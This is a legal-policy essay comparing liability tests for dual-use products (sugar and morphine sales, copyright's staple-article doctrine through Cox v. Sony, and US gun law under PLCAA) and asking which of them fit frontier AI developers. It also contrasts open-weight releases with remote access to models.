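# Legal tests for general-purpose tools with harmful uses, and which of them fit frontier AI

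## What do these laws have in common, and how do their tests differ?

Many products with ordinary, lawful uses, such as video recorders, rifles, encryption software and industrial chemicals, can also help someone commit a crime or injure other people. Legislators and courts have given quite different answers about when the people who make, sell or buy these products are responsible for their misuse. Under copyright's staple-article doctrine, selling a product in general commerce that has substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable for buyers' infringement. US firearms law puts checks on sales, while the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA) bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software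 and technology with both civilian and military uses, including encryption. Controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs, explosives or chemical weapons, depend on whether a chemical is listed, its quantity and its purpose. The most capable AI models now raise the same problem. Almost all their uses are harmless, but they might, rarely, help someone cause mass death, for instance with a biological weapon.

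Sugar is the simplest case. Illegal distillers and bakers both need a lot of it, and a grocer usually cannot tell them apart. A rule that held grocers responsible for every illegal still would mainly burden people who want to bake. But a grocer may know that the sugar is going to a still, and then it seems wrong for the sale to have no consequences.

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy over its sales of morphine to a doctor. The company had claimed the protection of an earlier case, in which the Court refused to treat sellers of sugar and cans as parties to a distillers' conspiracy because the evidence did not show that they knew of it. The doctor, John Tate, practiced in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and bought 79,000 half-grain morphine tablets from the company between November 1937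 and January 1940. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company had offered fifty per cent discounts on narcotics, and it kept supplying Tate after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it in 1936 that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source.

Justice Rutledge, who wrote the opinion, accepted that any article of commerce can serve an illegal end, but some goods are far more prone to misuse and so give the seller more notice of it: "Gangsters, not hunters or small boys," were the normal private buyers of machine guns. The nature of the goods affects what the seller can know, since a sudden jump in orders is at most suspicious for sugar but may be conclusive for a restricted drug. It also affects what a jury may infer about the seller's intent. Rutledge did not treat knowledge as always enough. In a footnote, he left open the possibility that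 a seller who makes casual sales to a known wrongdoer, and does no more than acquiesce, is not guilty. Direct Sales lost because it had spent years encouraging Tate's purchases, knowing that the profits could come only from his illegal trade. It argued that its whole duty was to obtain a signed order form for each sale, but the Court held that the paperwork gave it no immunity.

### The five choices

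A law of this kind has to settle what it regulates, what triggers it, what the supplier must know, who has the duty, and whether it applies before or after the harm.

The test may apply to a finished product, such as a rifle, or to a component of one. It may also apply to information, such as source code or a technical drawing, or to a transaction, so that selling a drum of a chemical requires paperwork but selling a bottle of it does not.

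The laws differ most in what triggers them. A court may ask whether the product has any substantial lawful use, whether its maker designed it for unlawful use, or whether its supplier intended that use. Agencies tend to prefer a published list or a threshold quantity, because a clerk can apply either without investigating anyone's intent. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses a purpose test. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Such a test covers substances that nobody had thought to list, but applying it requires finding out what the holder meant to do.

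Laws differ in the state of mind they require of the supplier. Some require none, while others require reason to suspect the wrong, actual knowledge of it, or a wish that it succeed. Much of the trouble comes from the difference between knowing that some customer will misuse a product and knowing that a particular customer will. Every large seller of sugar knows that some customer somewhere runs an illegal still. If a law accepts that general knowledge as enough, nearly every supplier of a useful product is liable.

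The duty may fall on the maker, distributor, retailer, exporter or buyer. There is a case for placing it on whoever can most easily see the warning signs, which is more often the retailer than the maker. The laws also differ in timing. Licensing, record-keeping and refusals to sell come before the harm, while damages and prosecution come after it and prevent harm only to the extent that suppliers fear them.

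When a court holds a supplier liable after harm has occurred, it usually does so through secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. One form is inducement, in which the supplier actively encourages the wrong, for example through advertising or instructions. Another is aiding and abetting, which requires the supplier to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably to help it succeed.

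One sentence of US patent law settles all five choices. Section 271, the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* (2002), makes anyone who sells a material component of a patented invention liable if they know it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement, unless it is a staple article suitable for substantial noninfringing use. The object is a component, and the trigger is its special design combined with the lack of a substantial lawful use. The seller must know of the special design and bears the duty, and liability follows the sale. A neighbouring clause makes anyone who actively induces infringement liable, with no exception for staple articles. A seller of ordinary goods is therefore not liable merely for selling them, but can be liable for urging buyers to infringe. Copyright courts borrowed both ideas, and the Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Cox v. Sony*.

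Copyright, firearms, encryption and precursor law settle the five choices in quite different ways:

| | Copyright's staple-article doctrine | US firearms law | Export control of encryption | Control of precursors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it regulates** | Supply of a product or service | Weapons, and sales by dealers | Products, software, source code and technology that go abroad or to a foreign person | Chemicals, and transactions in them |
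| **Trigger** | No substantial lawful use, or inducement | Type of weapon, status of the buyer, breach of a gun law | Place on a control list, destination, end user | Place on a list, quantity, purpose |
| **What the supplier must know** | Intent that users infringe, which a court may infer from a product with no other use | That the buyer may not have the gun, or reasonable cause to believe so; for many civil suits, a knowing breach of statute | Usually nothing: the licence rule applies whatever the exporter believes | Nothing for most records and registration; knowledge or reasonable cause to believe for serious offences |
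| **Who carries the duty** | Maker, distributor or service provider | Mainly the licensed dealer, also makers and importers | Exporter | Makers, distributors, retailers, sometimes buyers |
| **Before or after the harm** | After: damages and injunctions | Both: licences, background checks and records, then prosecution | Before: licence, classification or notice, with penalties for breach | Both: registration, records and refusals, then prosecution |

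These choices depend on one another. If legislators list a good and require a licence for it, prosecutors have to prove little about what the seller thought, but every lawful buyer bears some of the burden. Basing liability on intent leaves lawful trade undisturbed but doesn't stop the first harmful sale. The two methods can also reinforce each other. In the morphine case, Congress had already restricted the drug, so a jury could infer what the seller knew from an unusually large order.

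### How an AI model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and statutes often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model in-house. Several forms of remote access come next, in which people use the model over the internet, through a chat application or their own software, without holding the weights. Some developers also let remote customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. At the open end are open-weight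 releases, which let anyone download the weights. Most of these releases are not fully open source, because the developer keeps back the training code and data.

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on who the user is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes developers of closed frontier models as combining interventions in training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of use policies. When a developer releases a model's weights, people who download them get the effects of training but not the developer's own classifiers or enforcement, and those with the skill can train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer also can't recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which deters casual users, but determined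 ones will find copies elsewhere. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer who releases a model's weights gives up the power to gate access, monitor use and roll the model back. Their framework is hardly an argument against openness, since it was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. Tse and colleagues also see a limit on the danger, because running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

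A company that offers remote access to a model continues to see its customers' requests, as Direct Sales saw Tate's orders. After an open-weight release, there may be no one who sees how the model is used. A duty to notice suspicious users can therefore bind a company that runs the model on its own servers, but when people download the model, the developer's duties must apply mostly before release. This difference would matter less if open models were far behind the proprietary frontier, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advanced ones only several months behind. Rules that cover only remote access would therefore work for about that long before open models reached the same capabilities.

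Uplift is the amount by which a tool increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A model gives no uplift if it only recites a textbook the person already owns. How much uplift models give towards biological weapons is an empirical question, but the law would still have to choose what to compare them with. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related idea, marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. These additions accumulate, so each release may look acceptable compared with the last one even as the total risk rises. A legal test that compares a model with the AI already in circulation will pass more releases than one that compares it with no AI.

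### Why the choice of analogy matters

Lawyers reach for precedents when a technology is new, and with each precedent they adopt its five choices. Someone who compares a model to sugar will expect its developer to be liable only for encouraging misuse. Someone who compares it to morphine will find it natural to require a licence and monitoring for unusual orders. Comparing it to encryption leads to lists of controlled items and border controls. It also raises the question behind the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which is whether export rules cover a model that people use only remotely.

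*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) questions whether regulation should target the model at all. One model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A regulator who targets the model must rely mostly on technical features, such as its size or the computation used to train it, which are often poor proxies for harm. The paper favours regulating uses and effects, with attention to the whole chain of events and institutions through which a harm must pass.

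This argument is persuasive for hiring or legal drafting, where there is an employer or a law firm to regulate. It is weaker for deliberate mass killing, because the user is already committing one of the gravest crimes and another prohibition on use would deter very little. A regulator can still influence the suppliers along the chain, but these need not be AI companies, and controls could also apply to physical materials.

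In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) treated AI as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both peaceful and military uses or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. In an appendix, they compared it with chemicals, biological engineering, nuclear technology and cryptography, focusing on cryptography. AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. Because of these similarities, Brundage and colleagues thought governments might by default control AI as they had controlled cryptography. They warned that this "may well be a path we should avoid", given the trouble that export controls had caused for cryptographic algorithms and network security tools. They left open which norms from other dual-use fields apply to AI, and whether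 to apply them to the whole field or to individual algorithms, hardware, software or data.

The comparison with encryption holds only in part. AI's range of legitimate uses has widened. But a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, far more than it took to write an encryption program. A company can also offer a model's abilities without handing over the model, which has no close parallel in encryption software that runs on the user's own machine. Brundage and colleagues had already described this arrangement, which they called central access licensing. Customers would use a capability at a central location, under terms and speed limits, and never receive the code. They warned that attackers might reconstruct a model by querying it, and that power would become concentrated in a few organisations, which some participants in the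 workshop behind the report considered the biggest threat from AI.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) presents case studies of five precedents: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Each covers purpose, powers, governance and an instance of actual or alleged non-compliance. The paper's main lesson concerns verification. The OPCW can launch a challenge inspection within 12 hours of notice, and the state cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal means of verification, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme that came to light only through defectors.

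That contrast is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of inspections. When the United States rejected a verification protocol for the biological convention in 2001, its ambassador argued that a violator could still hide significant work in facilities it had no duty to declare. If he was right, biology lacks inspectors partly because inspection is harder there, and an AI treaty could face the same problem. All five arrangements are also commitments between states, and give little guidance on when a company is responsible for what a stranger does with its product. Some do reach private suppliers through domestic law. Governments apply the Wassenaar lists through their own export rules, which differ, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions both require their members to pass domestic legislation.

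## When is a supplier liable for copyright infringement by its users?

A supplier can be liable for its users' infringement under two doctrines of US copyright law. Vicarious liability applies to someone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and who profits directly from the infringement, even without knowing about it. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a casebook chapter, gives the example of a department store owner who was liable for a concession's sales of counterfeit goods, though he was unaware of them. Contributory liability applies to someone who intends the infringement and assists it. The staple-article doctrine is part of contributory liability and limits what a court may infer about a supplier's intent from the product alone.

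### From patents to the video recorder

The staple article doctrine comes from section 271(c) of the Patent Act. The section covers sellers of components because a patented invention is often a combination of parts, and someone can make infringement easy by selling the one unusual part and leaving the customer to add the rest. But if a patent holder could stop the sale of every part, the patent would extend to ordinary goods, such as screws and solvents, that the patent holder did not invent. The section therefore exempts staple articles "suitable for substantial noninfringing use". In *Dawson Chemical v. Rohm & Haas* (1980), the Supreme Court said that a patent holder may not control unpatented goods unless they are unsuited to any commercial use except infringement.

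The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court borrowed from patent law to fill this gap. Universal and Disney had sued Sony, which made the Betamax home video recorder, and the retailers that sold it. Many owners used the Betamax for time-shifting (recording a broadcast to watch later). Others could use it to copy programmes for sale. The court of appeals held Sony liable because it thought infringement was the machine's main or most conspicuous use.

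The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Some copyright owners did not object to time-shifting. Even when an owner did object, the Court held, private time-shifting was lawful because it was a fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. These lawful uses were enough to protect sales of the recorder, which "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

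"Capable" is easier to satisfy than the patent statute's "suitable", since a maker can point to lawful uses that customers have barely taken up. The analogy with patents was also rather loose, because a video recorder is not a component of a film as a valve is a component of an engine. The Court therefore considered the machine as a whole, and had no reason to decide what happens when only one of a product's several separable functions serves infringement. It did observe that Sony's only contact with Betamax owners was at the moment of sale. The separability of functions and the supplier's contact with users both matter more for software than they did for video recorders.

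### How much lawful use is enough?

The Court returned to the subject in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The companies Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that let people exchange files directly between their computers, and most of those files were copyrighted music and films. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for the companies because the software also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that *Sony* prevents courts from inferring guilty intent merely from a product's characteristics, but doesn't require them to ignore other evidence of intent.

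There was plenty of evidence of intent. The companies had advertised to former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that courts had found likely to be infringing. They had developed no filters, and their revenue rose with the volume of use. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement. It added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

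The majority decided the case on inducement alone and did not say whether the software passed the *Sony* test. Six justices did address that question, and they split three to three. Justice Breyer, writing for three, relied on evidence that roughly 10% of the files exchanged appeared to be lawful, which he compared with the roughly 9% of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had authorised. He also thought that the lawful share was likely to grow and that a stricter test would make inventors prove too much about a new technology's future.

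Justice Ginsburg, also writing for three, thought the companies had produced little more than anecdotes of lawful use. She reasoned that even a large number of lawful copies might not be substantial if infringing copies far outnumbered them. If 10% of a billion exchanges on a network were lawful, Breyer would protect the distributor because a hundred million lawful exchanges is a great deal, while Ginsburg would compare that number with the nine hundred million infringing exchanges.

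Breyer's 9% figure for the Betamax counted only authorised recordings. The *Sony* Court also found unauthorised time-shifting lawful, so the Betamax's total lawful use was far above 9%, which weakens his comparison with Grokster. But the Court had treated the authorised share as significant in its own right, which supports the comparison. No later Supreme Court decision has set a minimum percentage of lawful use.

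Two years before *Grokster*, Judge Richard Posner proposed a test that depends less on the proportion of lawful use. *In re Aimster* (7th Cir. 2003) concerned a service that let people swap files through instant messaging. Its operator encrypted the transfers and then argued it couldn't know what users were sending. Posner treated this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. He also thought a merely possible lawful use was no defence, and the operator had no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

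Posner went further, requiring that if a service had substantial infringing uses as well as real lawful ones, the provider show that eliminating or at least substantially reducing the infringing uses would have been disproportionately costly. A provider would therefore be liable for leaving out a cheap, effective filter, but not for leaving out one that would severely impair the service. The test resembles negligence, but it places the burden of proof on the provider.

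Copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer later argued for a similar approach, taken from product liability. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible when the maker released the product, and whether the reduction in harm would have outweighed the loss in usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the feasible changes to the Betamax would have hurt legitimate users and done little for copyright owners.

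### *Cox v. Sony*

Lower courts meanwhile applied a broader rule that made a supplier liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. That rule led to a billion-dollar verdict against Cox Communications, an internet service provider with about six million subscribers. This time Sony's music company was among the plaintiffs, who were major copyright owners suing over songs that Cox's subscribers had shared illegally. The Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* on 25 March 2026.

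The music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software traces illegal file-sharing to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. By its own account, Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, then cut off access until the subscriber responded. After further notices, it suspended access until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices, Cox could end the service.

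Cox said this system had stopped 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. Sony replied that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also quoted Cox employees who preferred to protect the revenue. The jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work.

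The Fourth Circuit then rejected vicarious liability, because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, and ordered a new assessment of damages. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a service to someone the supplier knows will infringe was culpable enough.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. One is to show that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, by encouraging it through specific acts. The other is to show that the provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet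 access has many lawful uses.

Thomas traced the limit on liability based on knowledge to *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). The defendant in that case had advertised the infringing use of its films, which the Court distinguished from a seller's indifferent knowledge that a buyer will act unlawfully. Thomas quoted Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster* to define a tailored service. He did not adopt her view of the 10% figure, because he did not need it to decide a case about internet access.

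Little of Posner's test in *Aimster* can survive *Cox*. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to reject the whole "knowledge plus material contribution" standard. *Aimster*'s cost test also depends on a supplier's failure to act on known infringement, and *Cox* holds that such a failure cannot by itself create liability. The cost of a filter may still matter as evidence. If a company has advertised to infringers, its refusal to install a cheap filter makes an innocent explanation less plausible. The company Aimster might well still lose today, since its tutorial used the swapping of copyrighted music as its example.

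Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting, and she thought the majority hadn't explained why it ruled them out. She would have ruled for Cox because a notice identifies only an internet connection. Cox couldn't tell whether the infringer was the subscriber, someone else in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, so nobody could infer that it meant to help a particular infringer.

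Sotomayor's second objection was that the majority's rule gives service providers no reason to keep a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Such a policy is one condition of the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a defence against liability for users' infringement. If knowledge can never make a provider liable, she argued, the defence is useless. In her example, an internet company could without risk sign up a customer who says that a rival has just disconnected him after years of piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule the majority adopted.

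Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences and imposes no liability, and that Congress had expressly said a provider's failure to qualify for them should not count against it. This is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't explain why Congress would offer protection against a risk that did not exist. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the DMCA anyway as extra protection. That seems more likely for companies that store users' files and might face vicarious or direct claims, but Sotomayor's prediction looks right for a company that sells internet access at a flat monthly fee.

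Congress could change the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, notes that the Patent Act already has a statutory standard for secondary liability and that Congress could write one for copyright, specifying what knowledge or contribution is enough for liability. Congress could also make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory.

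### What counts as the product?

The outcome of a test of substantial lawful use depends heavily on what the court treats as the product. A company might sell a large software package with thousands of lawful uses and include one small program that is good only for piracy. The company is safe if the court considers the whole package, but it may be liable if the court considers the small program alone. Patent law points toward the narrower view because section 271(c) refers to a component, but in *Sony* and *Cox* the Court could sensibly consider the product or service as a whole.

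A federal court in California considered this question on 5 May 2026 in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. Authors had sued the chipmaker, alleging that it trained language models on pirated copies of their books and contributed to infringement by its customers. NVIDIA distributes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build their own models. The plaintiffs said the toolkit included scripts (short automated programs) that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a training dataset containing about 196,640 books from a pirate collection.

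NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief on *Cox* that the authors suing it had not accused it of promoting or marketing the framework as a tool for downloading copyrighted work, and that the framework as a whole had substantial lawful uses. Judge Jon Tigar focused on the scripts rather than the whole framework. As TorrentFreak reports in *NVIDIA’s Shadow Library Scripts ‘Have No Other Purpose’ Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026), he contrasted the scripts with video recorders and internet access because the authors alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. He let the contributory claim proceed.

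The claim survived under both routes left by *Cox*. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, explains that Tigar treated advertising as only one example of inducement, and that writing and distributing code to fetch the infringing files could be another. He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged knowledge, since NVIDIA had itself used The Pile before helping customers obtain it.

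The ruling was less final than TorrentFreak's headline suggests, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The claim over the scripts may be harder to win at trial. The Pile contains more than the books, and NVIDIA said that it had trained one of the disputed models on other parts of the dataset. If customers had good reasons to download those parts, the scripts also had a lawful use, and the court would have to decide whether that use was substantial.

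The narrower view stops companies from protecting a piracy tool by bundling it with a word processor. But if plaintiffs may choose how small a piece to examine, they can probably find one with no lawful use in almost any complex product. *Nazemian* suggests a workable limit. A court could examine a separate program written for a particular task, as NVIDIA's scripts allegedly were, but it need not divide a general function, such as copying a file, into its lawful and unlawful uses.

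Applying the test to each customer separately would undermine *Cox*. A household with a dozen infringement notices against it may use its connection mostly for piracy, but the Court considered internet access as Cox sold it to everyone. The test may apply separately to each tool in a product, but not to each customer the supplier knows is infringing.

*Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided on 31 March 2026, is harder to reconcile with that. A photographer had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about images on its platform, and alleged that the company did nothing. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another California judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote on the ground that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. The judge allowed the direct, vicarious and contributory claims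 to proceed.

Frankfurt Kurnit provisionally concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. *Grecco* differs from *Cox* in that Twitter could have removed a photograph without cutting anybody off from the internet, and it knew exactly which image was at issue. But neither route to contributory liability in *Cox* depends on how precise the notices were, and doing nothing is hard to describe as active encouragement. Unless a higher court accepts a third route, the contributory part of *Grecco* looks vulnerable. The vicarious claim is more secure because *Cox* did not concern that doctrine.

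### AI companies invoke *Cox*

AI companies began citing the Cox decision almost at once. Robertson (2026), *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, reports that Nanonoble, a Singapore firm, used it in April against a contributory infringement claim by Disney. In July the image-generation company Midjourney asked a California court to rule that Disney's contributory claim against it failed as a matter of law. *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Midjourney was following a strategy that had already succeeded for OpenAI.

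Disney and Universal, which lost the Betamax case, are now suing Midjourney, along with Warner Bros. The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360 reports in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney answered that the studios had shown no clear and affirmative encouragement and had relied on inferences and the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's summary of the filing, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Both sides' arguments depend largely on what Midjourney itself did to promote copying, because the studios cannot win on contributory liability merely by showing that it knew what its users were making.

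Before *Cox*, a plaintiff had less to prove. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the *New York Times* to pursue a contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft because the companies might have materially contributed to users' infringement while knowing, or having reason to know, about it. Ochoa reads *Cox* as rejecting that standard. Stein also distinguished *Sony* because the AI companies had a continuing relationship with their users. That distinction now gives a plaintiff little help on a contributory claim, since Cox had a continuing relationship with every subscriber and won.

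Commentators disagree about how far the ruling protects generative AI. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, compares such systems to internet access and expects the decision to limit claims over what users generate. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS’s Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that a model trained on copyrighted books and optimised for human-quality writing might count as tailored to infringement, because its developers built it to fulfil requests for work in an author's style.

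The second argument is weak. Copyright protects particular expression, not style, so a pastiche of Cormac McCarthy need not infringe, and Shakespeare's sonnets are out of copyright. More importantly, a service counts as tailored to infringement only if it lacks substantial lawful uses, and a model that also drafts letters and fixes code has many. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do.

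*Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) also applied *Cox* to an AI developer, over how it obtained its data. Makers of adult films accused Meta of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to collect at least 2,396 of their films for training. Meta suggested that employees, contractors or visitors might have downloaded them for private viewing. On 11 June, Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California found this explanation implausible at the pleading stage. Several internet addresses had downloaded files on the same day whose names shared a keyword, including both pornography and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*.

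In their contributory claim, the film-makers alleged that Meta had helped its own employees to infringe. Judge Lee held that merely giving staff access to servers and networks would not be enough after *Cox*. But the film-makers also alleged that Meta had set up an algorithm and virtual private clouds for downloading copyrighted files, and she accepted this as inducement. She described these systems as "tailored" to infringement, which is the language of the other route to liability. This suggests that the two routes may overlap when a company builds the tool itself. The order gives little guidance on liability for infringement by a model's customers.

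### Does the doctrine discourage oversight?

Sony could not take back a Betamax it had sold or see what the owner recorded. A developer that releases open weights is in much the same position, unlike a company that offers remote access. One objection to the staple-article doctrine is therefore that it protects AI developers best when they keep no continuing relationship with users, even though most oversight depends on that relationship.

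The staple-article defence does not apply to vicarious liability, whose first element is the right and ability to supervise. The Ninth Circuit found that Napster had this ability because it controlled a central index and required users to register. The same court rejected the vicarious claim against the distributors of decentralised software in *Grokster* because they had no comparable control. OpenAI reserves the right in its terms of use to suspend or terminate accounts, which a plaintiff could cite as evidence of control. A plaintiff would have much less evidence of control against a developer that publishes its weights and keeps no accounts.

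*Nazemian* fits this pattern. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to amend it, because the authors had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools. According to Loeb & Loeb, they had not alleged that NVIDIA could stop customers from obtaining or using the infringing material. Giving customers the scripts and having no further involvement helped NVIDIA on the vicarious claim, but not on the contributory one.

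The plaintiff must show a direct financial benefit as well as supervision, usually because the infringement attracts customers. The plaintiffs in *Nazemian* also failed to show this benefit. Judge Lee took a broader view in the Meta case, reasoning that better training data makes a model more attractive and so brings in users, even if nobody is paying for copies of the films. If other courts apply that reasoning to infringement by users, companies that sell subscriptions will be more exposed to vicarious claims, and academic developers that charge nothing will have an advantage.

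The DMCA only partly protects AI companies from liability. Repeat infringers are hard to ban from a service that people can use without an account. Takedown notices also work badly, because a generated image is usually visible only to the user who asked for it, and by the time the copyright owner finds a copy, it is on another website.

Under a reform along the lines of *Aimster*, courts would judge AI companies by the precautions reasonably available to them. Besides the model's design, a court could consider whether the company filters requests and outputs, tests for weaknesses before release, and removes repeat offenders. In exchange, Congress might offer some protection from vicarious liability, so that keeping the ability to intervene would not increase a company's legal risk. Courts could have difficulty deciding what was feasible at the time of release, because methods change quickly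 and companies keep many of them secret.

*Cox* has already removed part of the legal risk of monitoring users. Under the old rule, monitoring could hurt a supplier by giving it knowledge of infringement, which was half of the case against it. Now a company can read every report of misuse without that knowledge making it liable for contributory infringement, and efforts to discourage misuse count in its favour, as Cox's warnings did. Sotomayor's approach would have kept more pressure on suppliers to act, but it would also have preserved a reason not to monitor users. She would have found Cox not liable because it didn't know who the infringers were, whereas a company that requires each user to log in often does know.

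## When are gun makers and sellers answerable for crimes committed with guns?

Congress protected gun suppliers through a statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), whereas judges developed copyright's protection for suppliers case by case. The gun industry already needed federal licences and had to check its buyers. PLCAA makes it hard to sue a gun maker over a shooting, but a dealer who knowingly sells to someone barred from having a gun can lose the licence, go to prison and be sued by the victim.

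### What PLCAA bars

Congress wanted to end lawsuits like those that Chicago and New Orleans brought against the gun industry. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun stores and four distributors, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance, an old legal wrong that covers unreasonable harm to the community. The city complained of extra costs for its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans argued that gun makers were negligent because they had not adopted technology that would let only the registered owner fire a gun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), plaintiffs representing 30 states brought such lawsuits.

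PLCAA, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone, including a government, from suing a manufacturer or seller over harm that results from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, ammunition or a component of either. Courts do not have to consider what share of a gun's uses is lawful, whereas the Supreme Court did consider this for file-sharing software in *Grokster*. But PLCAA protects manufacturers, importers and gun dealers only if they hold a federal licence.

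The act has six exceptions. One allows a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment. This applies when the seller supplies a gun to someone they know, or reasonably should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and that person then does. An example would be a shopkeeper who sells a pistol to a man ranting about killing his wife. Carelessness is enough, but it must concern a particular buyer. *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide for litigants from the gun-control group Everytown Law, adds that the victim needs a valid claim under state law, because PLCAA preserves such claims but doesn't create them.

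Another exception, which lawyers call the predicate exception, allows a suit if a company knowingly broke a state or federal law on how guns are sold or marketed, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm for the law to count it. Congress gave two kinds of example: falsifying sales records, and helping to sell a gun when the company knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the law bars the real buyer from having one.

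PLCAA's exception for defects in design or manufacture lets a hunter sue if his rifle goes off when he drops it. But if someone commits a crime by deliberately firing a gun, PLCAA treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injuries. A murder victim's family therefore can't use the exception to argue that the maker should have designed a safer gun. New Orleans made that argument, and Menell and Nimmer wanted copyright courts to hear a similar one.

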